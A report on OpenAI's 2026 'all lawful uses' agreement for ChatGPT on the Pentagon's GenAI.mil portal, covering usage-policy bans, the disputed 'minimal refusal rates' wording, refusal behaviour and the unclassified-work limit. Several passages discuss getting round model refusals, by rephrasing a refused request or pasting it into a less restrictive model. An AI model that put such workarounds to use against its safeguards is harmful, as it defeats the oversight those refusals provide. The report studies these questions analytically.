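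The Pentagon again relies on the human operator to catch errors. Operators can do this only if they have time and better information than the model. Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not blame an AI model for the strike, but a model working from the same data could easily have repeated the wrong label, and its operator might not have noticed.

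In NSPM-11, Trump also required agencies to test AI systems and ensure they are reliable, and he gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Good testing would answer much of the objection, perhaps better than a supplier's ban could, because the department can test models on its own tasks. The testing would still have to be fast enough to meet Hegseth's demand that the latest models reach troops within 30 days of public release.

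### What a supplier's ban would add

If a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons prohibited only what was already illegal, the Pentagon would lose little by accepting it. Its refusal suggests that a ban would have some effect.

Officials reply that the drawback of a ban is that it gives a company a say over operations. A supplier might interpret "mass surveillance" broadly and object to something the department's lawyers had approved. Such disputes are likely because key terms are unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition even of lethal autonomous weapons. The officials' reply is a reasonable defense of the government's authority to decide, but it does not show that the law already prohibits everything the ban would.

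A contractual ban could prohibit some lawful uses, such as profiling Americans from purchased data, and would remain in place if the department later relaxed its own policy. Even a term that only restated the law would let the supplier treat an illegal use as a breach of contract. Washington Technology notes that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain about a violation of its own agreement.

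The protection would still be fairly weak. Tillipman says that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Other transaction agreements fall outside that disputes process, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Either way, the surveillance or strike would probably be over before anyone ruled on it, and the supplier might never learn of it.

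### Changing the law

Congress could close some of these gaps without changing any supplier's contract, because if it banned a use by statute, "all lawful uses" clauses would no longer allow that use.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved one such proposal in June 2026 as part of the annual defense policy bill. According to Liang, it would write the review process from Directive 3000.09 into law and require that people can supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. NOTUS reported that the text does not spell out what human judgment would involve, and Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

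The House Armed Services Committee's version left more to the Pentagon. It told the department to update its policy and consider many of the same issues. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. Congress had still not finished on 13 November, when *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck* (Ruebner, 2026) urged Democrats to block unrelated provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

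## What OpenAI removed and what it kept

When OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" in February 2026, it set aside a usage policy that it had already loosened once for military customers. The best evidence of what it removed is the policy's text and a few short news reports, which partly conflict.

### From a military ban to a weapons ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The new version prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it dropped the words "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

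Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal rules that were easy to remember. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons or injure people. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

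Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the product was not itself part of a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, then a safety engineer at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, said the wording put compliance with the law ahead of safety, and noted that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Her objection applies more strongly to the GenAI.mil deal, in which OpenAI accepted the law as the only contractual limit on use.

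Despite the original ban, the Pentagon was experimenting with a version of OpenAI's models as early as 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which summarizes reporting by Wired. It did so through Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's technology. A usage policy binds only the customers who have agreed to it, so it may not apply to someone who gets the same model from another company on different terms.

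OpenAI still held the Pentagon to its usage policies when it announced the prototype agreement in June 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By then, the policies no longer barred military work in general, but they still barred weapons development, as Kundu pointed out in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

### The policy in force in February 2026

OpenAI revised the policy again on 29 October 2025 to give all its products the same rules. The *Usage policies* (2025) then stayed unchanged for a year, so they applied to ordinary customers when OpenAI made the GenAI.mil deal.

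The weapons ban in this version covers "weapons development, procurement, or use" and expressly includes conventional weapons. Read literally, "procurement" includes some of the contracting paperwork that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to help with, so a contracting officer who asked it to tidy up a missile contract would break the policy. OpenAI probably wouldn't have enforced the ban that way, but a customer with three million eligible users wouldn't want to rely on that assumption.

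This weakens a common argument that the clause changed little. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes the "all lawful use" requirement as hardly relevant to unclassified work. One source told Axios that staff would be making PowerPoint slides, not developing autonomous weapons. That is probably true of most users, but some of those slides will be about buying or using weapons, and the October policy made no exception for paperwork.

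The policy also barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". A deal OpenAI negotiated presumably counts as approval, so this ban would not have blocked the Pentagon even without an "all lawful uses" clause. The weapons ban had no similar exception, so OpenAI had to override its published policy by contract to let the Pentagon work on weapons.

### Conflicting reports of the deal

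In their Reuters story, Jeans and Seetharaman did not define the "user restrictions" that OpenAI had removed or the "guardrails" that remained. "User restrictions" most naturally means rules about what users may do, which would be the usage policy. Elsewhere in the story, the reporters distinguished between safeguards that companies build into their models and guidelines they ask customers to follow, but they did not say which of the two OpenAI had removed.

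In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, published on the same day by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the clause left OpenAI unable to impose its own view of acceptable use, "either for moral or technical reasons". But the company was offering the Pentagon the same ChatGPT that everyone else can use, with its standard guardrails still in place, and the model could by default refuse some prompts. The article cites unnamed people briefed on the matter, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon responded to Semafor's questions.

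OpenAI's own account differs on one point, since it promised a "custom version" of ChatGPT. It also said that its safeguards would "promote robustness and reliability" while "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI may have meant that it would keep the usual refusals and saw no conflict between them and the clause, or that it would adjust them so that they did not block lawful requests.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (15 February 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift "the guardrails that apply to ordinary users". Four days later, Axios wrote that the three models had "lifted their ordinary safeguards". These reports contradict Semafor's account of OpenAI if "guardrails" and "safeguards" mean refusals, but not if they mean usage policies.

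Together, these reports best fit an agreement in which OpenAI lifted contractual limits on use but largely kept the model's refusals. In that case, the "user restrictions" in the Reuters story would be bans in the usage policy, and the remaining "guardrails" would be refusals and perhaps filters. No source sets out the terms, so this is an inference.

A later statement supports it. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February to explain the separate deal for classified networks, OpenAI wrote that it had been and remained "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". The past tense appears to cover the GenAI.mil deal, made less than three weeks earlier. However, OpenAI was defending a controversial contract at the time, and the word "key" leaves open the possibility that it had removed lesser safeguards.

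The descriptions "the same ChatGPT" and a "custom version" may differ less than they seem to. Nextgov reported that developers had to build ChatGPT Mil separately to protect sensitive data. OpenAI could have done that by adding separate hosting and data protection to a model that behaves as it does for the public.

But a separate version also lets OpenAI train different refusals. The company had offered government customers custom models for national security "on a limited basis" since June 2025. The disputed contract document that The Intercept obtained suggests that the Pentagon wanted this, although OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Albergotti also described the product almost seven months before staff could use it. The Semafor report is therefore fairly good evidence of what OpenAI intended in February, but weaker evidence of how ChatGPT Mil behaves now.

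The reports also differ on how much of the usage policy OpenAI removed. Reuters reported that it removed "many" restrictions, while Semafor's account implies that OpenAI could not impose any. OpenAI may have kept some terms, such as rules against copying the model, because they do not limit what it can be used for. Reuters may also have counted refusals among the restrictions that OpenAI kept.

### The usage policy's bans, one by one

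The table below shows how an "all lawful uses" clause would affect the bans in the October 2025 policy that matter most for military work. Its entries are inferences from the policy and US law, on the assumption that the clause overrides the policy wherever the two conflict.

| Ban in OpenAI's usage policy | What the clause would probably permit | What would remain illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, procuring or using weapons | Work on lawful weapons, including buying them | Biological and chemical weapons |
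| Terrorism or violence | Planning lawful combat | Terrorism and war crimes |
| Damaging or breaking into other people's systems or property | Authorized cyber operations and attacks on military targets | Hacking by staff without authority |
| National security or intelligence purposes without OpenAI's approval | Any lawful work of this kind | Spying outside an agency's legal powers |
| Monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorization | Much intelligence work on foreigners, and some analysis of purchased data on Americans | Unreasonable searches, and wiretaps without a required court order |
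| Facial recognition databases without consent, and live biometric identification in public | Most such uses abroad, and some at home | Uses that violate constitutional rights |
| Classifying people by their behavior or traits, or predicting crime from a profile alone | Profiles of foreign commanders and some screening of staff | Unlawful discrimination, and arrests without probable cause |
| Deceit and impersonation | Military ruses and propaganda for foreign audiences | Fraud, and feigning surrender in order to attack |
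| Political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Very little at home; the position on foreign elections is less clear | Most campaigning on duty, and interference in US elections |
| Automating high-stakes decisions without human review | Many decisions about staff, benefits and security | Decisions that violate due process or discrimination law |
| Getting around OpenAI's safeguards | Possibly, attempts to talk the model out of a refusal | Little, if the user has authorized access |

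The weapons ban would change the most. Nearly everything the US military does with conventional weapons is lawful in some circumstances, so very little of the ban would remain. It would still apply mainly to biological and chemical weapons, which treaties and US criminal law prohibit. Nuclear weapons are different because the United States may lawfully maintain its own arsenal, but their design information is classified, and staff cannot put it on GenAI.mil.

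The bans on biometric identification and social scoring would also become much weaker. Their wording closely follows the list of prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems. No general US law contains the same list. The American military collected large numbers of fingerprints, iris scans and face photographs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the clause would let it use ChatGPT for related work. A chatbot with file uploads is a poor tool for identifying people in live video, but it could help someone write software that does this.

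The ban on automated decisions may be the most important loss for the routine work that GenAI.mil is meant for. The policy required human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, medicine, essential government services and national security. An ordinary employer would break it by uploading 200 job applications, asking ChatGPT to rank them and rejecting the bottom half unread. If the clause has displaced the ban, a Pentagon personnel office that did the same might break no term of the contract unless the ranking were discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. Department rules may still require a person to check, but OpenAI could not necessarily enforce them.

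Military deception has a long and mostly lawful history, and the clause would allow an officer to draft a false radio message meant to mislead an enemy unit. But Congress bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda inside the United States unless a law specifically authorizes it. The same text could be permitted or prohibited depending on its audience, and ChatGPT would usually have no information about the audience beyond what the user provided.

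The effectiveness of the remaining refusals depends partly on whether OpenAI kept its ban on "circumventing our safeguards." An ordinary customer who tricks ChatGPT into answering a prohibited question breaks the policy and may lose access, but it is hard to find a law against doing the same thing with a chatbot that one's employer has authorized. If the ban lapsed along with the others, staff could rephrase a refused request until the model answered it, without breaching the contract as long as the use was lawful. If OpenAI kept the ban, such workarounds could breach the contract even when it otherwise permitted the request. Jeans and Seetharaman's phrase "some guardrails remain" is consistent with either possibility.

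Other bans, such as those on child sexual abuse material, criminal threats and "illicit activities" in general, would still hold in practice because the conduct is a crime whatever the contract allows. Losing a few others would not matter much. For example, OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty, which is not usually illegal, but a military academy could still discipline a cadet who used ChatGPT to cheat.

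### The terms Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI was the last of the three companies now on the portal to agree. Google Cloud (2025) and the Department of War had announced the Google and xAI deals in December. Jeans and Seetharaman described those deals only as "similar" to OpenAI's. Albergotti wrote that Google and xAI had both accepted the "all lawful use" clause and "even removed some model-level restrictions".

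If that is right, Google and xAI conceded more than OpenAI did. Staff using Gemini or Grok would have both the contractual permission and a model less likely to refuse. But the evidence is a single sentence without a named source, and Google and xAI did not respond to Semafor's request for comment. "Model-level restrictions" is also ambiguous. Google already lets commercial developers adjust some of Gemini's safety filters, so it could have loosened those for the Pentagon without training a new model, which would not necessarily make the model itself more willing to answer.

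Google's later deal for classified networks followed a similar pattern. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it retained "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Those terms apply to a different network, but they make it more plausible that Google was also flexible about GenAI.mil.

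OpenAI also wrote on 28 February that other AI labs, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies instead. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this comparison. Its description seems at odds with GenAI.mil, where the reports suggest that Google and xAI had relaxed their usage policies as well.

xAI went furthest of the three. According to Axios, a senior administration official said in mid-February that one lab was "ok" with all lawful use "at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. The official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but sources familiar with the talks said this was less clear-cut. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers, but these do not establish what Google or xAI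 changed in their models for GenAI.mil.

### OpenAI's employees and the argument about Grok

Albergotti reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. AI companies had reason to worry about this, because Google gave up its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after employees protested in 2018. Albergotti also suggests that Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms in 2025 could help competitors recruit people who object to military work. OpenAI could expect the same problem if it signed.

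Keeping the public model's refusals may have made the deal easier for employees to accept. Managers could say that the Pentagon was getting a product OpenAI already considered safe enough for the public, and that no employee would have to train a more compliant one. No source reports this motive, but it would explain why OpenAI agreed to such a broad clause yet apparently left the model mostly unchanged.

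A person familiar with the discussions told Albergotti that some employees favored the deal because they thought OpenAI should offer the military its technology to avoid giving Grok an advantage. Albergotti does not say whether they were worried about lost business or about safety. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has mocked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" for their approach to safety, so an OpenAI employee might well have thought the Pentagon would be better off with a more cautious model.

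The business argument is that the Pentagon was about to get used to another company's chatbot, and habits formed on a platform with a million users are hard to change. But Gemini was already on the portal, so Grok would not have had it to itself. Grok did not get a head start in the end either, though employees could not have known that in February.

The safety argument is weaker, because adding ChatGPT to the portal did not remove Grok. Lopez presents the choice of three models as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". If ChatGPT refuses a request, an employee can paste it into another model. On the veterans' test questions, GPT 5.2 refused about twice as often as Grok 4. If the versions on GenAI.mil differ in the same way, Grok would answer many requests that ChatGPT refused, so OpenAI's refusals would keep its own model out of some military work without preventing the work.

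ChatGPT's presence on the portal could still bring modest benefits, but only if ChatGPT Mil keeps the refusals that Albergotti described. Most people probably do not try a second chatbot after a refusal, and a user who gets a warning about civilian casualties may reconsider. Officials can also compare the other models on the portal with a more cautious one.

### Limits OpenAI has restated since the deal

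Five months after accepting the clause, OpenAI published limits for government customers. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), dated 8 July, says they apply to the company's "existing work with the Department of War". OpenAI had consulted David Kris, an outside national security expert, and held listening sessions with staff. The sessions suggest that employees' views still mattered after the February deal.

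OpenAI wrote in the principles that it would not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. These limits restore part of what the clause probably removed. The personnel office that rejected applicants without reading their applications could violate the second limit, which covers decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights or legal status, although hiring is not among OpenAI's examples.

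The principles are much looser on weapons than the ordinary usage policy, which bars customers from using ChatGPT to develop a rifle. They do not rule out offensive military operations, and targeting is "not categorically disallowed", so a military partner may be able to use ChatGPT to help choose a target. OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process. It does not require a person to approve each action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

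Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government sales, told Nextgov at the launch of ChatGPT Mil that the product was "grounded in our national security principles". This confirms that OpenAI considers those principles relevant to GenAI.mil, but not that they are in the contract. A company cannot normally change an agreement by publishing a statement on its website, so the Pentagon could cite "all lawful uses" to defend a use that is lawful but contrary to the principles.

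OpenAI would then have two main ways to act on its principles. It says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership after "sustained or systemic misalignment", although its right to do so would depend on the contract. It could also train the model to refuse the use, and the principles list "model behavior specifications" among the possible safeguards. Keeping control of refusals would help OpenAI most here, but the government might have to approve the change to the model under President Trump's June memorandum.

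OpenAI's latest *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, moves closer to making the principles binding. It keeps the general weapons ban but adds a section that lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case. Each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. In effect, the company has written down a procedure for the kind of exception it made for the Pentagon in February. The section also holds "all customers and uses" to its requirements on human judgment and to the principles' limits on domestic surveillance and evading oversight.

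Read literally, "all customers" includes the Defense Department. But the new wording changes nothing for Pentagon staff if the GenAI.mil contract excludes the usage policy or uses the February 2026 version. If the contract incorporates the policy "as amended" but makes an exception for lawful military uses, the parties could dispute whether the policy or the exception prevails.

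## The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also tried to change how often OpenAI's models refuse requests, according to contract documents that The Intercept published on 8 September 2026. One defines a category of "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the wording comes from a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected that wording. The dispute matters for GenAI.mil because the disputed document has the same number, P00003, as a contract modification that the two sides signed on 6 February, three days before they announced that ChatGPT would join the portal.

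### The lawsuit and the contract papers

The Intercept, working with the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, got the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold some material, such as military secrets and confidential business information. The Intercept links to copies on the group's website.

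Outsiders had few other ways to see the terms. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 award, are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. *HQ08832590012*, the award's record in the private database HigherGov, gives dates and sums but not the contract's wording.

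The release of more than 400 pages covers the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later changes to them. Officials blacked out much of the text. The legible parts show that the department could give the companies test data based on military tasks and brief them on its missions and on threats. The companies agreed to brief the military, join tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through) and forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. According to The Intercept, all four contracts also mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

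The arrangement therefore included adapting models to military work from the start. This is consistent with Kundu's report that OpenAI was already offering custom national security models. The new element in P00003 is the reference to refusals.

### The wording of P00003

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in a list of what OpenAI had to deliver. One item is "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". A definition describes mission models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept found nothing in the legible text about what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

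A refusal rate means little unless the set of requests is specified. Suppose staff send a model 10,000 requests, of which 9,990 are paperwork and ten ask for help choosing targets. If the model refuses only those ten, its refusal rate is 0.1 percent, but it is useless for targeting. GPT-5 Mini refused nearly all of the Army veterans' questions but none of the multiple-choice questions about military rules.

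OpenAI could therefore have met a loose version of the clause with a model that still refused most of what the Pentagon cared about. "National security problem sets" suggests that the department had harder requests than paperwork in mind, and the blacked-out text may include its plan for testing them.

### Signatures, confirmations and denials

OpenAI and the government signed a separate form. According to The Intercept, it indicates that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to an expanded version of P00003. The form is good evidence that the two sides completed a modification with that number, but weaker evidence that they kept the definition, because successive drafts can carry the same number.

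The Intercept had other reasons to think it had the final text. It had asked the Pentagon only for executed contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. When it asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the document with the phrase was part of the final agreement, the lawyer said it was the signed and executed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then got in touch. He suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into sharing the correct contract, then stopped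 replying.

Days later, the government's lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the department would provide the correct one, but gave no date. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have released it.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document appeared to be an early draft that the Pentagon had proposed before OpenAI gave feedback. OpenAI rejected the wording, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

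Bliss's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts. If the two sides had signed the definition on 6 February and removed it three weeks later, Bliss's statement could still be true, but Evans's would be false. Both denials also cover any other active contracts between OpenAI and the department. Poulson reports a separate contract with US Cyber Command. Neither denial rules out different wording with a similar effect, such as a promise to reduce unnecessary refusals.

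OpenAI's account is probably right about the signed text. The account is specific, and the company would risk a lot by lying about a document that the government has promised to release in a lawsuit. It also fits OpenAI's 28 February statement that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the government's lawyer may at first have relied on the same file without checking it against the signed copy.

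Still, this account rests mainly on statements by the two parties to the contract. Either could have tried to settle the matter by publishing the relevant page with the rest redacted. OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract when the dispute arose. The Intercept also has an interest in the matter, because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. But in its headline, The Intercept claims only that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI's account supports that.

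Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts four weeks before the signing. The separate request for low refusal rates, even if OpenAI turned it down, suggests that Pentagon negotiators did not expect that language to stop a model from refusing.

### The version of 27 February

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the contract again on 27 February, when they agreed terms for classified networks. This modification, presumably P00004, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but officials blacked out all the text beneath it. If Evans's account is correct, OpenAI had rejected the definition, but it apparently still expected to refine models for national security work three weeks after signing P00003.

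The redaction is not evidence that the disputed phrase survived. If Bliss's statement is accurate and this version is among the active contracts, the phrase did not survive. Officials may have redacted more of the text because it concerned secret networks.

Two other additions concern how OpenAI might stay involved after it delivers a model. One provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help staff set up and use the company's systems. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that direct US operations. The other is a section titled "System Oversight", which officials blacked out completely.

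The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers it received. That comparison may be misleading, because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which could well include such a section.

### Mission models and ChatGPT Mil

The dates suggest, but do not prove, that staff now use the mission models on GenAI.mil. The two sides signed P00003 on a Friday and announced the ChatGPT deployment the next Monday. OpenAI also said the deployment built on its pilot program with the office that had made the 2025 award. P00003 may therefore be the modification that put ChatGPT on the portal.

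Even so, one modification can add several unrelated tasks. The Intercept's two articles quote no passage about GenAI.mil and do not connect the mission models with it. Later versions of the contracts list extra deliverables, but officials blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The ChatGPT deployment could be one of these deliverables or fall under a separate agreement, so the wording of its terms is not publicly established.

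The public descriptions suggest two different products. The mission-model task is development work in which OpenAI has to test models on national security problems and refine them. For the portal, OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, and Albergotti reported that it would keep the public version's guardrails. It launched with a model called 5.4 Terra, a name that seems to follow OpenAI's ordinary version numbers.

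None of this is conclusive. "Custom" could include extra training to reduce refusals, and a model with an ordinary name could have had that training too. OpenAI also listed planning and mission support among the portal's uses, which are closer to the mission models' purpose. But the simplest explanation is that the mission models are a separate project, and that the definition would not have applied to ChatGPT Mil even if OpenAI had signed it.

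The Pentagon could still put a mission model on the portal once the model passed the security checks. Users would probably notice the difference quickly, because they could compare its replies with those of the public ChatGPT. On a classified network, far fewer people would see the replies, and those who did could not freely describe them.

### How much the phrase would remove

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal rates" probably means a model with "little or no safeguards". The context partly supports this reading, because a public chatbot refuses many requests about spying and targeting, and a model meant for that work would need much looser restrictions.

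But refusals are only one kind of safeguard. A model that answers almost everything could still run behind a filter, under monitoring or on a network with no connection to weapons. Developers can also lower a refusal rate without making a model answer dangerous requests. In its safety evaluations, OpenAI tests both whether its models answer harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. One test prompt asks for a Spanish translation of "How do I build a bomb?" A model that learns to translate the question will refuse less often, with no obvious loss of safety.

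A third approach replaces refusals with partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI had traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. The paper's alternative depends on whether the answer itself is safe, so the model can explain the general idea and leave out the dangerous details. A Pentagon employee who needed those details would still not get them, although the model would technically not have refused.

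The table applies four possible meanings of "minimal refusal rates" to three requests. Its entries are inferences, since neither side has said what the phrase meant.

| Possible meaning | Edit a contract to buy missiles | Rank targets for a lawful strike | Plan an attack on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no safeguard in the model | Edits it | Ranks them | Helps |
| Refusal of unlawful requests only | Edits it | Ranks them | Refuses |
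| Fewer mistaken refusals of harmless requests | Edits it | Probably refuses | Refuses |
| Partial answers in place of refusals | Edits it | Discusses general principles without a ranking | Gives no operational help |

The four meanings would make little difference for the paperwork that most GenAI.mil users do, but they differ on targeting. The second comes closest to Hegseth's policy of allowing any lawful use. A model that follows it would be hard to build, because whether a strike is lawful depends on facts such as who is in the building and what the attacker knows about them, and a model usually has only the user's description.

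To make the model help with every lawful strike, a developer would have to train it to accept such descriptions, and it would then also help users who were mistaken or lying. In practice, a model that refused only unlawful requests could be fairly similar to the one Khlaaf fears.

Partial answers do not seem to have solved the Pentagon's problem either. Yuan and colleagues published their method in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5, but the later GPT 5.2 still refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. The Pentagon would probably need a model trained specifically for military work to get answers to them, and the mission-model task appears to describe that kind of training.

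Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its announced red lines, which he listed as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. He said the signed agreement also prohibits these uses. A model could refuse all three and still answer nearly every other military request, including many about targeting in which a person makes the decision. OpenAI could therefore have rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates" and still be building models that refuse much less often than the public ChatGPT.

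Khlaaf's concern applies whichever version the two sides signed. She also objects to companies choosing the guardrails for a state's use of force, which she considers a government's responsibility. This objection is slightly at odds with her worry about a model without safeguards, since OpenAI's control over refusals is one of the few checks on the Pentagon that do not depend on the Pentagon.

Khlaaf has suggested a partial solution in her criticism of another part of the contracts, which asks AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products. She calls that a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. The same argument applies to the mission models, which OpenAI would help test under its own contract. An outside evaluator with access to the models could measure which realistic military requests they refuse, regardless of the final wording of P00003.

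## The limit to unclassified work and the later classified agreement

Pentagon staff may use ChatGPT Mil only for unclassified work. This limit does not depend on OpenAI's usage policy or the model's training, and it excludes most of the work that worries critics of military AI. But it restricts only the information staff may enter, so they can still use the product for any lawful purpose that does not involve classified information. The limit applied to OpenAI's Pentagon work in general for 18 days, until the company made an agreement that covered classified work.

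### What the limit excludes

According to the February Reuters story, the military typically uses unclassified networks for administration, while work on classified networks can include mission planning and weapons targeting. AI researchers told Reuters that a chatbot's mistakes in classified settings could be deadly. Staff cannot give ChatGPT Mil a secret target list or war plan, so it cannot directly introduce errors into one.

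The limit to unclassified work still leaves most of the department's work open to ChatGPT. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, including routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Unclassified work can still involve serious decisions, because officials classify information by the damage its disclosure could do to national security, not by the damage a bad decision could do. For example, a commander can end an officer's career without using classified information.

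Some weapons work is unclassified too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that AI could speed up the aerodynamics, physics and simulation work involved in developing a weapon, according to DefenseScoop. He was talking about AI across the department, not specifically GenAI.mil. But much technical data on American weapons is controlled unclassified information, which ChatGPT Mil is allowed to handle, so engineers could use it for part of this work.

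The boundary between unclassified and classified work is also harder to see when staff combine information. US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something the separate facts do not. A single fuel delivery reveals little about a coming operation, but a logistician who asked ChatGPT Mil to combine a month of fuel, ammunition and transport records might get a summary too sensitive for the unclassified portal without realizing it.

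The most contentious case is purchased data on Americans, which the unclassified limit does not keep off the portal. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought access to Americans' location data and used it without a warrant, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this. There is no public evidence that anyone has put such data into GenAI.mil.

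### Paperwork, planning and combat

Officials describe mostly mundane uses. One OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians at the combatant commands could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transportation requirements. The Joint Staff's logistics directorate might use it to simplify documents. Northern Command, which defends the United States itself, might use it for planning, allocating resources or responding to disasters with the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

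These were ideas offered on launch day, not reports of what staff had done. They also go beyond filling in forms, since a plan for sending troops to a flooded city affects civilians directly, even if every document involved is unclassified.

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov, on condition of anonymity, that they do not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. This is evidence of what they intend, but neither side has published a contract term prohibiting that use. An "all lawful uses" clause would permit lawful combat use unless another term excluded it.

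OpenAI also says ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. That is a good reason not to expect it aboard a drone or in a trench where the enemy is jamming communications. But it does not apply to a headquarters with a reliable connection, where officers do much of the planning for combat. The XVIII Airborne Corps had already used another model on the portal to write an operations order for an exercise.

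Michael compared the portal to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which the department controls through written policies. He said its users were "the average employee", not the troops fighting under Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East. The comparison is reasonable for a simple search but less convincing for a tool that can write an entire plan.

### The evidence on actual use

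There are no published figures for how staff use ChatGPT Mil, how often it makes mistakes or how often it refuses a request. The available evidence covers the whole portal and mostly dates from before ChatGPT arrived.

| Claim about GenAI.mil | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff built 100,000 agents, or customized assistants, in about two weeks | Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, April 2026 | Does not show how many anyone uses |
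| A short-staffed team wrote its best report to Congress in five years | Glassman, April 2026 | He did not identify the report |
| A report to Congress that takes 200 staff hours could take five | Michael, June 2026 | An illustration, apparently not a measurement |
| Staff entered tens of millions of prompts in six months | Department of War, June 2026 | Does not show what they asked |

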